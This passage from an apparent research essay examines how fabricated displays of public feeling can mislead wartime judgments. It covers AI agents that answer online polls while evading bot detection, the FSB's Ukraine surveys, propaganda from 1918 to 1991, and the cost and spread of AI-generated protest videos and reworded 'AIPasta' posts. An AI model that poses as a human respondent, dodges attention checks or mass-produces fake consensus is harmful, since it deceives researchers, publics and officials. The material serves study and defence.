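Fake respondents can also answer online polls. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. The agent's software sends a language model each question, the answers given so far, and the age, income, education and other details of an invented person. It then enters the model's reply with realistic pauses, mouse movements and typing errors.

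Researchers use attention checks to catch bots and careless respondents. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials of these checks, a pass rate of 99.8%. Westwood also tested whether the agent would reveal itself by doing tasks that few people can do, such as translating into Mandarin. It declined 97.7% of the time.

A single extra instruction changed the agent's answers. When Westwood asked which country was America's main military rival, the agent named China in 86.3% of trials. After he instructed it never to answer negatively about China, it named China in 11.7% of trials and Russia in almost all the others. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Those polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

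The numbers are so small because the race was close, but an estimate of public resolve usually measures how many people hold a view rather than which side leads. Suppose a pollster asks 1,600 people whether they would defend their country, and 48% say yes. Adding 52 fake respondents who say yes raises the figure to 49.6%. Raising it to 60% would take 480 fakes, or 23% of the enlarged sample. If observers care mainly about which side has a majority, a forger could more easily influence a question on which opinion is evenly divided, such as whether to accept a ceasefire.

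Researchers disagree about how common AI respondents already are. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested seven platforms and found that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one of their five best AI detection tests, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific, a survey company, paid for that study, and Westwood objected that outsiders could not verify its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat and conflates separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and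 another used to advise it.

The detection studies are reassuring mainly about people who take surveys for money. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an expert who knew all the detection methods built an agent that none of them ever caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for a payment of $1, so the researchers thought it would be useless to a fraudster. But an intelligence service doesn't need to make a profit, and at that price the 480 fake patriots would cost about $3,000. The service would also need accounts on the right survey panel, and the better platforms check who is enrolling.

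Pollsters can avoid much of this by choosing respondents themselves. Westwood considers polls that dial random phone numbers or sample postal addresses probably immune, and *Public opinion trends in American society* describes the concern as almost nonexistent in face-to-face interviews. However, war makes these methods the hardest to use.

### The FSB's surveys of Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the FSB had access to polls suggesting that Ukrainians would resist. Miller and Belton described these polls in the Washington Post's *Russia’s Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed* in August 2022, using copies that Ukrainian intelligence obtained. In April 2021, a firm with close ties to the FSB found that 84% of Ukrainians would regard any further Russian advance as an occupation and 2% as a liberation. A second poll in late January 2022 found that 48%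 were ready to defend Ukraine.

Surveys that the FSB's Ukraine directorate commissioned in February 2022 were more encouraging for the Kremlin. Two analysts who saw the documents describe them in RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*. Only 27% of Ukrainians trusted the president's office and 11% trusted parliament, although 68% supported the army. Forty percent, concentrated in the south and east, said they would not defend Ukraine, and about half of this group said they would "adapt and survive" in a war.

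Ukrainian officials told Miller and Belton that the 48% figure should have meant millions of people ready to take up arms, but the FSB may have concluded from it that only a minority would fight. An occupier can be in serious trouble long before half the population resists. If one in a hundred of roughly 40 million Ukrainians had taken up arms, Russia would have faced 400,000 more fighters. The 40% who would not fight were also poor evidence that Ukrainians would welcome Russian forces, since a person can refuse to join an army and still hate the invader.

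Some in Moscow nevertheless expected Ukrainians to welcome Russian forces. Security officials told Miller and Belton that the FSB kept sending the Kremlin optimistic assessments, and that its officers were arranging apartments in Kyiv in the days before the invasion. It is unclear whether the Kremlin ever received an accurate account of the poll results. Watling and colleagues put more of the blame on Russia's leaders. They report that senior Russian intelligence officials recommended delaying the invasion until the summer because the conditions for it did not yet exist. Watling and colleagues think Russia's agents exaggerated their influence in Ukraine, and that its leaders had ordered the services to prepare an occupation on a timetable, not to judge whether it would work. Andrei Kolesnikov, a Russian political analyst, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that officials were in the "captivity of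 their own understanding of reality".

These accounts are compatible, since an agency can mislead a leader who has made clear what answer they want. Much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian agencies, which have an interest in making the FSB look foolish, but Western officials corroborated key details for the Post.

The invasion soon tested the forecast. Civilians took up arms, and residents of occupied Kherson and Melitopol held large protests, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia had a secret plan to wipe Ukraine off the face of the Earth* (2022). Russian forces had come without the fuel and ammunition for a long campaign, and they retreated from around Kyiv. The polls still had some value. Watling and colleagues found that where Russian troops held territory, they recruited enough collaborators to control it.

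RUSI's analysts stressed that a survey taken before an invasion cannot show how people will feel once bombs are falling, and that air attacks have often made populations more determined. But the analysts also underestimated Ukraine. In the FSB's survey, 51% of Ukrainians thought their army could repel an invasion, which the analysts considered worryingly far from professional opinion. American intelligence agencies underestimated Ukraine as well. Even a Ukrainian security official hesitated to phone subordinates on the second day of the war, fearing they had changed sides, and was stunned when they answered and followed orders.

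This error occurred without synthetic media. The FSB had accurate evidence about Ukrainian opinion, but the failure came in interpreting it, passing it on or acting on it. If someone had also supplied fake videos of Ukrainians longing for Russian rule, it would be hard to tell now whether they had made any difference.

### What observers expect to see

Political scientists have found similar habits in governments that were under less pressure to please a dictator. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo studied how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. The study draws on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports.

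The explanation that best fits these cases is one Yarhi-Milo calls selective attention. Intelligence agencies concentrate on the enemy's weapons and troops because they have built up expertise in counting them. Leaders pay more attention to information that is vivid, meaning concrete, personal and emotionally engaging, even if the enemy could have produced it at no cost. They may ignore a costly signal that is dull or does not fit their expectations. The main vivid evidence in the study was leaders' impressions of their opponents from personal meetings.

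A video of a weeping mother in the enemy's capital is vivid in Yarhi-Milo's sense, unlike a table of tax receipts. Applying the theory to video is an inference, because Yarhi-Milo studied judgments of what enemy governments intended, not of what their people would endure. If the inference is right, a leader may give a video more weight than analysts would. Agencies that mainly count missiles may also have less expertise to correct the leader.

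Observers' theories also affect which signs they notice. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of an official who believes that governments start wars to distract people from trouble at home. This official would see unrest in an enemy country as a warning of aggression, while a colleague without the theory would see little connection between the two. The same protest footage could therefore lead one adviser to recommend waiting for the regime to weaken and another to recommend preparing for an attack.

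Officials can misjudge even their own public. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,852 American foreign policy professionals' estimates of public opinion with the answers of 13,687 members of the public. The professionals included officials, congressional staff, academics and journalists. Across 24 questions in seven rounds of surveys between 2004 and 2024, the correlation between estimated and actual support was only 0.06. In earlier studies of domestic issues, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.82.

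When professionals misjudged the public, they usually thought it was more inward-looking and less willing to make sacrifices abroad than it was. In 2020, for example, 91% of them overestimated how many Americans wanted to reduce the country's commitment to NATO. Professionals who supported an active foreign policy themselves made the same mistake, so they were not simply assuming that the public agreed with them. Kertzer and colleagues attribute the errors to a stereotype of an isolationist public. The professionals' estimates were most accurate in 2024, mainly because public opinion had moved closer to the stereotype, especially on arming Ukraine.

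These professionals lived among the people they were judging and could look up the polls. A foreign enemy has less information. Kertzer and colleagues draw on a theory that people project their own views onto groups they see as similar and use stereotypes for groups they see as different. Most governments at war presumably see the enemy's population as different, so a fabricated display that fits a stereotype may be believable even if it is crudely made. The study did not test this, and it measured policy preferences, which are only loosely related to endurance.

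### Which evidence is hardest to fake

The table lists evidence of public resolve, roughly from the easiest to fake to the hardest.

| Evidence of public resolve | What a forger would have to do | How genuine evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clips and posts | Generate them and run some accounts | They do not show how many people agree |
| Opt-in online polls | Get AI agents onto a survey panel | People who volunteer for polls may be unusual |
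| Phone and face-to-face polls | Corrupt the interviewers or the results | Frightened people hide their views |
| Crowds seen by independent witnesses | Bring real people to the square | Governments can order or pay people to attend |
| Tax payment | Falsify accounts that must roughly match state spending | Employers may deduct tax whatever workers think |
| Enlistment | Produce recruits who turn up in real units | Conscripts have no choice, and volunteers may need the money |
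| Desertion | Make soldiers actually leave, or fake many separate records | Bad officers or missing pay may be the cause |
| Migration | Move large numbers of people past foreign border guards | People flee bombing even when they support the war |

The order assumes that the observer can see the behaviour itself or an independent record of it. A defence ministry can announce that 100,000 men have volunteered whether or not they have, so the announcement is weak evidence of resolve even though volunteering itself would be strong evidence. An enemy can check the claim by asking prisoners how they came to join. Migration comes last because officials in neighbouring countries count the migrants, although a government can distort the count by closing its borders. A video of deserters belongs in the first row because the video alone doesn't establish that anyone deserted.

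Evidence that is hard to fake also tends to arrive late. A clip takes minutes to reach a leader, while a change in desertion or tax receipts may take months to become clear. Some of this evidence does not exist until after the leader has made a decision. For example, Ukrainian civilians volunteered to fight in large numbers only after Russia had invaded.

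## Propaganda and misread morale from 1914 to 1991

Governments forged evidence and misjudged enemy populations long before generative AI, but the forgeries seldom caused the misjudgments. Histories of propaganda often fail to distinguish between changing a population's morale and changing an enemy's estimate of it. A leaflet that persuades German soldiers to surrender lowers their morale, whereas a false report that they are about to surrender can change a British general's estimate of their morale without changing the morale itself. Most propagandists of the two world wars were trying to lower morale and rarely set out to mislead enemy leaders about public feeling, although some of their fabrications reached officials anyway.

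### The British leaflets of 1918

In 1918 Britain ran its propaganda against Germany from Crewe House in London, under the newspaper owner Lord Northcliffe. The novelist H. G. Wells directed the German section until July. Its leaflets gave German soldiers news that their commanders were withholding, with shaded maps of lost ground and diagrams of the growing American army. The staff could get a news leaflet to German soldiers about 48 hours after writing it, mostly by balloon. They sent 1.7 million leaflets in June and 5.4 million in October.

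Some of this material was disguised as German. A weekly "trench newspaper" looked like a German publication, with the Kaiser's head in its title, and 250,000 to 500,000 copies of each issue were printed. Agents smuggled pamphlets into Germany inside the covers of books by respected German authors. Swiss and Scandinavian newspapers printed "London Letters" by a supposed sympathiser with Germany, who described how much food Britain had, and German papers reprinted them. Crewe House maintained that the news in the disguised material was true. One leaflet for German naval ports listed dead or captured U-boat commanders, which sailors there could easily check.

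The letters about food were also evidence of British resolve. Northcliffe wanted Germans to believe that the Allies had an "immutable will" to continue the war, because he thought most Germans tolerated the current offensive only as the quickest way to peace. He therefore tried to lower German morale by raising Germans' estimate of their enemy's resolve. An official British statement that food was plentiful would have been weak evidence, since Britain had reason to say so whether or not it was true. The same claim was more believable from someone who seemed to want Germany to win.

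British officials also prepared a forgery for their own public. Airminded's *Downward, inward persuasion* describes a leaflet in which the Kaiser and Field Marshal Hindenburg, the German commander, thanked British engineers for striking in May 1917. It could work only if the engineers cared how their strike looked to the Germans. The plan was to drop it on the strikers from "sham German aeroplanes", but apparently nobody did.

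Crewe House judged its success largely by German complaints. Hindenburg announced that his soldiers had handed in 84,000 enemy leaflets in May 1918 and 300,000 in July. Most prisoners from the last four months of the war had British leaflets on them. These figures show that the leaflets reached German soldiers, but they are little evidence of persuasion. The German army was paying for leaflets, at three marks for the first copy of a new one, and prisoners are a poor guide to the soldiers still fighting.

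### Whether propaganda caused the German collapse

After the war, General Ludendorff, who had directed the German war effort with Hindenburg, partly blamed British propaganda for the army's moral collapse. The British readily agreed. The Spectator (1920), reviewing Sir Campbell Stuart's book on Crewe House, had "no doubt" that the campaign, which cost £31,360 in its last four months, had hastened the end of the war. Their agreement is weak evidence that the propaganda worked, because the defeated generals wanted an excuse and the propagandists wanted credit.

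The timing also counts against Ludendorff's claim. Crewe House sent out most of its leaflets after the Allies had started winning in the summer, and it began distributing three million leaflets meant for the German interior only just before the armistice. According to a report that reached the British Foreign Office in September, German soldiers had often thrown leaflets away or laughed at them, but now picked them up eagerly because recent events had shaken them. Ludendorff's own propaganda against the western Allies failed, and he blamed public opinion in their countries. Leaflets seem to have worked mainly on men who already had good reason to think they were losing.

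According to Barth (2014), *Stab-in-the-back Myth*, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Ludendorff recognised in September 1918 that the war was lost and blamed the politicians. Nationalists later claimed that revolutionaries at home had stabbed an undefeated army in the back. Hindenburg repeated the claim to a parliamentary committee, although the army's leaders had privately pressed for an armistice because they expected a military collapse (*What was the stab-in-the-back myth that tormented inter-war Germany*, History is Now Magazine).

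The home front really was breaking down that autumn, and Germans could see it in their daily lives. The blockade and Germany's military defeats explain much of the breakdown even without Crewe House's leaflets. The leaflets may have sped up a collapse already under way, but nobody at the time collected evidence that could separate their effect from the effect of defeat.

### Delmer's black radio stations

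Black propaganda conceals its source, often by posing as the enemy's own people. Britain's main practitioner in the Second World War was Sefton Delmer, a journalist who had grown up in Berlin and knew Hitler personally. He worked for the Political Warfare Executive, a secret government body. Smithsonian magazine's *The Fake British Radio Show That Helped Defeat the Nazis* describes his station Gustav Siegfried Eins, which began broadcasting on 23 May 1941. Its speaker, "the Chief", posed as a Prussian veteran and devoted Nazi disgusted by corrupt party officials. Peter Seckelmann, an exiled writer of detective stories, played him from a studio in an English country house.

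Delmer thought appealing to anti-Nazi Germans was pointless because he believed there were hardly any. The Chief therefore posed as a patriot who attacked the party, so listeners could enjoy the broadcasts without feeling disloyal. Delmer called his recipe "cover, cover, dirt, cover, dirt". The cover was accurate news and entertainment, including a lot of pornography, and the dirt was the damaging lie. His writers took their facts from prisoner interrogations, German newspapers and the reports of returning bomber crews. A later station, Soldatensender Calais, offered German soldiers sports results, dance music and forbidden jazz, along with false reports about where the Allies would invade.

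The Chief's gossip often gave listeners a selfish reason to act. According to HistoryNet, he once set off a run on the shops by saying that officials' wives were buying up all the woollen goods. Even listeners who still supported Hitler could have joined in, simply to get a coat before they ran out.

Delmer's organisation measured its audience by questioning prisoners. After the Normandy landings, more than half of those questioned said they had listened to its stations for soldiers. The interrogators had no comparable way to find out whether listeners fought less hard. Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, said after the war that the printed propaganda his aircraft dropped had merely supplied Europe with toilet paper.

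Some forgeries failed because nobody noticed them. *Black Boomerang*, a web history that takes its title from Delmer's memoir, describes forged German stamps with Heinrich Himmler's portrait, meant to suggest that he was planning to replace Hitler. The post office delivered letters bearing the stamps as usual. The British also dropped excellent copies of German ration books. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, then printed bad copies and told Germans they were British, presumably to make people wary of any book they found.

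Germany ran similar stations. *Hitler's Airwaves* (Bergmeier and Lotz, 1997) describes "Secret Stations" that claimed to be run by opposition groups inside enemy countries but were based in Berlin's Olympic stadium.

### What kept Germans fighting

Shils and Janowitz (1948), in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, tried to explain why German soldiers fought on for so long and why Allied appeals to them succeeded or failed. Their main explanation was the soldier's primary group, the men he lived and fought beside in his company. The group gave him comradeship and esteem, and his ties to it helped determine which appeals he responded to and whether he surrendered. Nazi convictions contributed very little to the army's "extraordinary tenacity", according to a passage quoted in Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016).

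If this is right, the Chief's stories about party officials targeted a loyalty that mattered little at the front. A soldier could believe them and still not want to desert his friends. The explanation is harder to apply to civilians, because they did not serve in a military company and the police made it dangerous to give up.

The best evidence on civilians comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947). In June and July 1945 the Survey's staff interviewed 3,711 Germans in 34 towns across the American, British and French occupation zones. The tonnage of bombs dropped on these towns ranged from none to almost 50,000. Interviewers asked one group directly about air raids and asked another mostly general questions about the war, raising bombing only near the end.

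Psychologists and social scientists then read 500 of the general interviews and rated each person's morale at the beginning and end of the war.

| Morale | Beginning of war | End of war |
|---|---|---|
| High | 32% | 6% |
| Moderate | 51% | 16% |
| Low | 17% | 78% |

They judged bombing to be the main reason for the decline in 36% of cases and other military events to be the main reason in 44%. Morale did not fall in proportion to the number of bombs. It differed most between unbombed and lightly bombed towns, and it was no worse in the most heavily bombed towns than in similar towns hit by far fewer bombs. This was partly because people with poor morale tended to leave after the early raids.

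Germans had reasons to tell an occupying power that they had lost faith in the war early, so the absolute figures may be too high. The comparisons between towns are more reliable because those reasons were much the same in every town. But the Survey's staff acknowledged that the comparisons understate the total effect of bombing, since people in unbombed towns heard about the raids and took in evacuees.

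Germany still kept fighting. The Survey attributes this to terror, propaganda and habits of obedience, which stopped low morale from turning into resistance. In 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested about one in every 1,200 German adults for a political or religious offence. Heavy bombing also made people apathetic and therefore easier to control.

American researchers did a similar study in Japan, leaving out Hokkaido, Shikoku and some remote areas. They estimated that 10% of Japanese thought in December 1944 that Japan could not win, and that 68% did just before the surrender. Most people still obeyed until the emperor announced that the war was over.

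### What the Allies expected from bombing

Allied leaders who hoped that bombing would break German morale were largely right about what Germans felt. By the beginning of 1944, three-quarters of Germans regarded the war as lost, but the war in Europe lasted another 16 months. These leaders wrongly assumed that people who had despaired would stop working or force their government to stop fighting.

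According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the Allied command never tried to collect systematic data on German morale and did not use the preliminary information it had. It could have done both, since the Survey's staff got usable results from captured letters, prisoners of war and foreign workers. Physical damage was easier to estimate, but the estimates could not show what people who lost their homes would do next. A 1944 study, *The Social and Political Effects of Air Raids on the German People*, estimated that about 65,000 people were losing their homes each week and that 1.6 million houses were unusable.

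There is no sign that Germany planted evidence to encourage this mistake. Even perfect intelligence might have made it worse. In March 1944 the German security service reported from the Munich region that morale had reached a new low and that ordinary people were saying, "One ought to make an end." An Allied analyst who obtained it would probably have concluded that the bombing was about to succeed.

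The Survey's staff still thought that lighter raids spread across more towns, guided by proper data, might have had a much greater, "perhaps even crucial", effect on morale. Their own explanation of why Germans kept working gives some reason to doubt this, because the police controlled lightly bombed towns too.

### Japan and North Vietnam judge American resolve

Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 with no means of conquering the United States. A plan they adopted that November relied on early victories, and on Germany defeating Britain, to destroy the American will to continue. Isolationist feeling in the United States had been strong and genuine, but it was evidence about whether Americans wanted to enter a war, and Japan needed to know how they would react to an attack. The day after the raid on Pearl Harbor, Congress declared war with one vote against.

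North Vietnam's leaders had better evidence about American opinion, since the world's press covered anti-war marches in American cities. Bui Tin, a North Vietnamese colonel who later left the country, said in 1995 that the leadership had followed the movement on the radio every morning and drawn confidence from it. The movement was genuine, and Hanoi was right that Americans would tire of the war, but the marches were a much poorer guide to when that would happen. In November 1972, three years after some of the largest marches, Americans re-elected Richard Nixon by a landslide, and he bombed Hanoi heavily the following month.

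### When planted evidence reached officials

The Chief did mislead American diplomats in Berlin, who heard the station before the United States entered the war and thought it was real. According to Smithsonian magazine, they told President Roosevelt about it as evidence of growing friction between the Nazi Party and the army. Delmer had wanted to divide Germans, but he instead gave a friendly government a false idea of how divided they already were. Roosevelt supposedly laughed when he learned the truth. The story includes no decision that he made because of the broadcasts.

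In the last months of the Second World War, Germany planted evidence of its willingness to fight on. Boghardt's *Covert Legions*, a US Army history, traces the effort to August 1944, when Allen Dulles, the American intelligence chief in Switzerland, cabled Washington that a million German troops could hold out in the Alps for six to twelve months. He used a cipher that the British had warned him was compromised. An officer of the SD, the SS intelligence service, obtained a report describing the American concern, probably from one of Dulles's intercepted cables.

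Hitler had no plan for a last stand in the Alps, but the SD fed American agents false reports of preparations for one, and Goebbels planted stories in the German and neutral press. They hoped the threat would lead to separate peace talks with the western Allies. By March 1945 American analysts were describing provisions for 100,000 men and 80 "crack units", based mostly on reports from agents and prisoners. The deception worked as well as it did because it matched what the Americans already feared.

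Boghardt rejects the usual story that this "Alpine Redoubt" tricked General Eisenhower, the supreme Allied commander, into leaving Berlin to the Soviets. Eisenhower had already abandoned the push for Berlin when the most alarming reports appeared, and he had good reasons, including the Red Army's position about 20 miles from the city. Most Allied intelligence officers doubted the redoubt existed in any strength. Boghardt suggests that some American officers may have played up the reports to persuade the British, who opposed the new plan. Planted evidence can therefore be cited to justify a decision it did not cause.

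The redoubt was supposed to hold SS units and Nazi leaders, so it was little evidence of ordinary Germans' resolve. The Werwolf, a Nazi guerrilla organisation that probably never had more than 5,000 members, was closer to a fabricated display of public resolve. In the spring of 1945 its members, or people claiming to be members, murdered about half a dozen Allied-appointed mayors. In April Goebbels set up a radio station that reported real and invented Werwolf attacks and urged Germans in occupied areas to join in.

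American soldiers mostly met civilians who were tired of the war. One boy with anti-tank training had stayed out of the fighting because his mother had forbidden it. Army intelligence soon dismissed the Werwolf as a threat to Allied forces, but some officers still expected a large underground movement after the war. The army dealt harshly with suspected saboteurs and spies to deter such a movement. It executed two Hitler Youth members, aged 16 and 17, as spies nearly a month after Germany surrendered. The fear of an underground movement also came from prisoners' stories and the Nazis' real plans, so it is impossible to say how much Goebbels's broadcasts contributed.

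### Reading the enemy's broadcasts

Analysts could also learn from broadcasts they knew to be propaganda. During the war, staff at the US Federal Communications Commission studied German broadcasts for signs of what Germany's leaders intended or feared. The political scientist Alexander George later checked their reasoning against captured German records. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1955) examines how such analysts tried to foresee an opponent's actions. George's 1959 book set out 20 case studies, according to the CIA's review of it, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*.

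In the most impressive case, British analysts studied German propaganda that in 1943 was promising retaliation with a new weapon. They assumed that Goebbels would not deliberately mislead his own people about something so important, and concluded that the weapon existed. They also assumed that he would not raise hopes more than three months ahead, which let them estimate when Germany expected to use it. Germany did have such weapons, the V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 rocket.

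The American analysts missed German concern about an Allied landing in North Africa in 1942 because nobody had briefed them to look for it. They kept searching the broadcasts for signs of concern about an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe. George concluded cautiously that propaganda analysis could be a useful diagnostic tool for certain kinds of problem. He could score only the inferences that surviving records confirmed or contradicted, and most of his cases concerned government plans, which are easier to find in an archive than evidence of a population's endurance.

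The British inference worked because one ministry controlled what Germans heard and would have been blamed for a broken promise. This made the threat of retaliation a little like a public threat that a leader cannot easily back down from. An anonymous message from a supposed citizen puts nobody's credibility at risk, so an analyst cannot reason from it in the same way.

### What earlier forgers lacked

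Delmer needed only one good actor and a script to fake a disillusioned officer, but a fake newsreel of Berliners demanding peace would have required hundreds of extras and a convincing street.

Delivery was just as difficult. Balloons needed the right wind, leaflet drops risked bomber crews, and Germans who tuned in to enemy radio could face the death penalty. The SD got its false reports to Washington only through agents and newspapers. Delivery was not much easier by the 1980s. During its war with Iraq, Iran tried to win over Iraqi Shia through radio and print but largely failed. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* attributes this to limited reach, poor targeting and a lack of audience feedback. In 1991 Iraq claimed to have shot down dozens of allied aircraft, but Western reporters checked and found the claim false.

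A propagandist who wanted to reach both publics with the same forgery usually needed two operations. The British had to plan a flight by fake German aeroplanes to show their own strikers a forged letter from the Kaiser. On social media, a single fake video of an enemy crowd can reach citizens and officials on both sides within hours, often because people who believe it share it.

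## How displays of public feeling are fabricated, spread and detected

A forger working for a state at war can invent scenes in which the enemy's people, or the state's own, seem tired of the war, eager to win it or full of hatred for the other side. A single clip can affect several audiences differently, and the table lists what the forger might want each to believe.

| What the fake shows | Enemy's leaders | Enemy's public | Forger's own public | Third states |
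|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy's people are weary | Their people will not bear much more | Most people here want peace | Victory is close | The enemy is not worth arming |
| The forger's own people support the war | Waiting will not bring better terms | The war will be long | Most people here support the war | This side is a safe ally |
| The enemy's people hate the other side | Nothing useful | Nothing useful | A compromise would be dangerous | The enemy is to blame |

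The AI-generated clip of Iranians chanting "we love Israel" is closest to the first type, because it shows a population that has stopped supporting the fight. Goebbels's radio reports of invented Werwolf attacks are an older example of the second. A forger could produce the third by faking a street interview in which passers-by in the enemy capital laugh about a bombed school.

Two of these combinations matter most for judging an enemy's resolve. Fake footage of the forger's own people supporting the war can mislead the enemy's leaders, while fake footage of the enemy's people looking tired of the war can mislead the forger's own side, including officials who do not know that a colleague or sympathiser made it.

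Most fabricated displays invent an event. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such inventions from fakes that use a real person's identity and from genuine footage that is deceptively edited or described. A forger can also alter a genuine news picture of a rally by thinning the crowd or erasing a banner. People who were there can confirm that the rally took place, which makes the altered picture more believable.

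Some AI propaganda is openly artificial. Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) describes Lego-style animations that the Iranian side has published about the 2026 war with the United States and Israel. An animated crowd may be effective propaganda, but hardly anyone would treat it as evidence of what real people feel.

### Making a clip

Someone who wants to fake 15 seconds of an anti-war march in the enemy's capital can type a description of the street, the weather, the chants and the shaky phone camera into a text-to-video model. The model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the description, until a scene appears. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a Swiss defence report, explains that developers train such models for still images by adding noise to real pictures and teaching the model to remove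 it. Video is harder because faces, light and background have to stay consistent from one frame to the next.

In November 2026 Google cut the price of its Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash model to $0.07 per second of 720p video and raised the maximum clip length from 10 seconds to 15, according to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A 15-second clip of a fake march would therefore cost $1.05, and a forger who discarded nine attempts out of ten would spend $10.50. The model can also change the background or lighting of a finished clip on request and keep faces and clothing consistent across camera angles.

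MAGI-2, from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, generates a 30-second shot at the higher resolution of 1080p for 15 yuan, or about two dollars. According to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026), users can give it up to 20 images, videos and sound recordings as references. A forger faking a rally in a public square could presumably include photographs of the real square. Sand.ai also plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so that others can run and modify it.

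These models are not unusual for late 2026. According to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), one of the top three models for quality has downloadable weights, sound is a standard feature, and clips normally last 15 to 30 seconds. Genuine phone footage of a protest is often no longer than that. A forger who needs a longer video can join several shots and compress the result, which hides some of the faults.

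### How a clip reaches officials

A generated street scene may contain nothing that identifies a place or date, so the forger adds both in the caption. The account that posts it can make it seem more credible. Many accounts sharing false material on X had blue check marks and words such as "Iran" or "news" in their names, according to *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), a guide from the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Particle News' *X cuts payouts for unlabeled AI war videos* reports that X said it had shut down a Pakistan-based operation that posted AI war clips from 31 hacked accounts under variations of the name "Iran War Monitor". Automated accounts can also make a clip look popular by sharing it and commenting on it.

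People then share the clip on other platforms. Someone may share a post from X in a Telegram channel, and a reader may put a screenshot of it on Instagram. Meier explains that each step can hide the origin of a message and make it more credible. Soviet intelligence used the same method in the 1980s to spread the story that the US Army had created AIDS. The story appeared in an Indian newspaper in 1983 and reached an American CBS broadcast in 1987.

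Translating a video brings it more viewers and creates another opportunity to deceive them. Viewers who don't know Persian depend on the subtitles to learn what an Iranian crowd is chanting, so false subtitles can make a genuine protest about water shortages look like a demand for surrender.

Officials and state-linked newspapers sometimes pick up fakes. The Tehran Times shared an AI-generated satellite image of a destroyed American radar in Qatar, and the post had almost a million views. Ward (2026), in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran*, reports that President Donald Trump said he had called his generals to check whether videos of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire were real. The generals could tell him because the navy knows the location and condition of its ships, but they could not have determined so quickly whether the Iranian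 public was losing its resolve.

### Imitating a consensus in text

A forger who wants a view to look widespread may do better with thousands of short posts than with one video. Propagandists have long had many accounts paste the same message, but platforms and researchers can easily find identical text. A language model can reword the message for each account, a technique researchers call AIPasta. One account posing as a mother might complain about the price of bread, another posing as a student might complain about conscription, and both conclude that the war must end. Software that counts posts by mood would register these posts as a change in public opinion.

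For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, journalists, influencers and political consultants. In Taiwan, those who tracked foreign propaganda worried less about single convincing fakes than about efforts to make certain views look more common than they were. Interviewees also said AI was useful for working in several languages and for avoiding detection. These are the impressions of people close to the problem, and they concern elections, so they don't establish how much of this kind of propaganda circulates in a war.

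Some wartime campaigns are crude. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* (2026) cites a report that traced one deepfake campaign to the Iranian government. The accounts had posted identical videos and captions at coordinated times. A campaign with varied wording and irregular timing would be much harder to recognise, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless campaigns.

### Who makes the fakes

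Governments make some fakes themselves and can hire contractors or rely on volunteers for others. Contractors are not always willing to deceive. The Indian creators whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed often made their use of AI obvious, because a hidden fake could bring lawsuits or damage their reputation. An anonymous contractor working against a foreign enemy has less reason to fear either. Volunteers include partisans and members of a diaspora who want one side to win, and many share clips they believe are real.

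Other people fabricate these displays for money. Users with close to 100,000 followers could earn hundreds of dollars a month from X, according to Briefly's *X to ban users from earning revenue*. At about a dollar a clip, a month's income would pay for several hundred attempts.

A person paid for views has no particular reason to mislead an intelligence service, and may post a weary Iranian crowd one day and a triumphant one the next. Such people probably favour other subjects, since explosions attract more viewers than a queue of tired people does. The fakes that AFP's fact-checkers found in March 2026 included depictions of captured American soldiers and a destroyed US fleet. An analyst who does not know who made a clip cannot tell whether it reflects a government's strategy.

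### X's rule on AI war footage

On 3 March 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the company would stop paying users who posted AI-generated war videos without disclosing this. X would suspend them from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days after a first offence and remove them permanently after a second. It was X's first rule requiring any AI disclosure, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. But accounts could still share the videos, as 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) points out.

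The rule applies to "AI-generated videos of an armed conflict". It is unclear whether X would apply it to a fake peace march or street interview set far from the fighting, so the rule may miss many fabricated displays of public feeling. It also gives a government that does not want X's money no reason to stop posting such videos.

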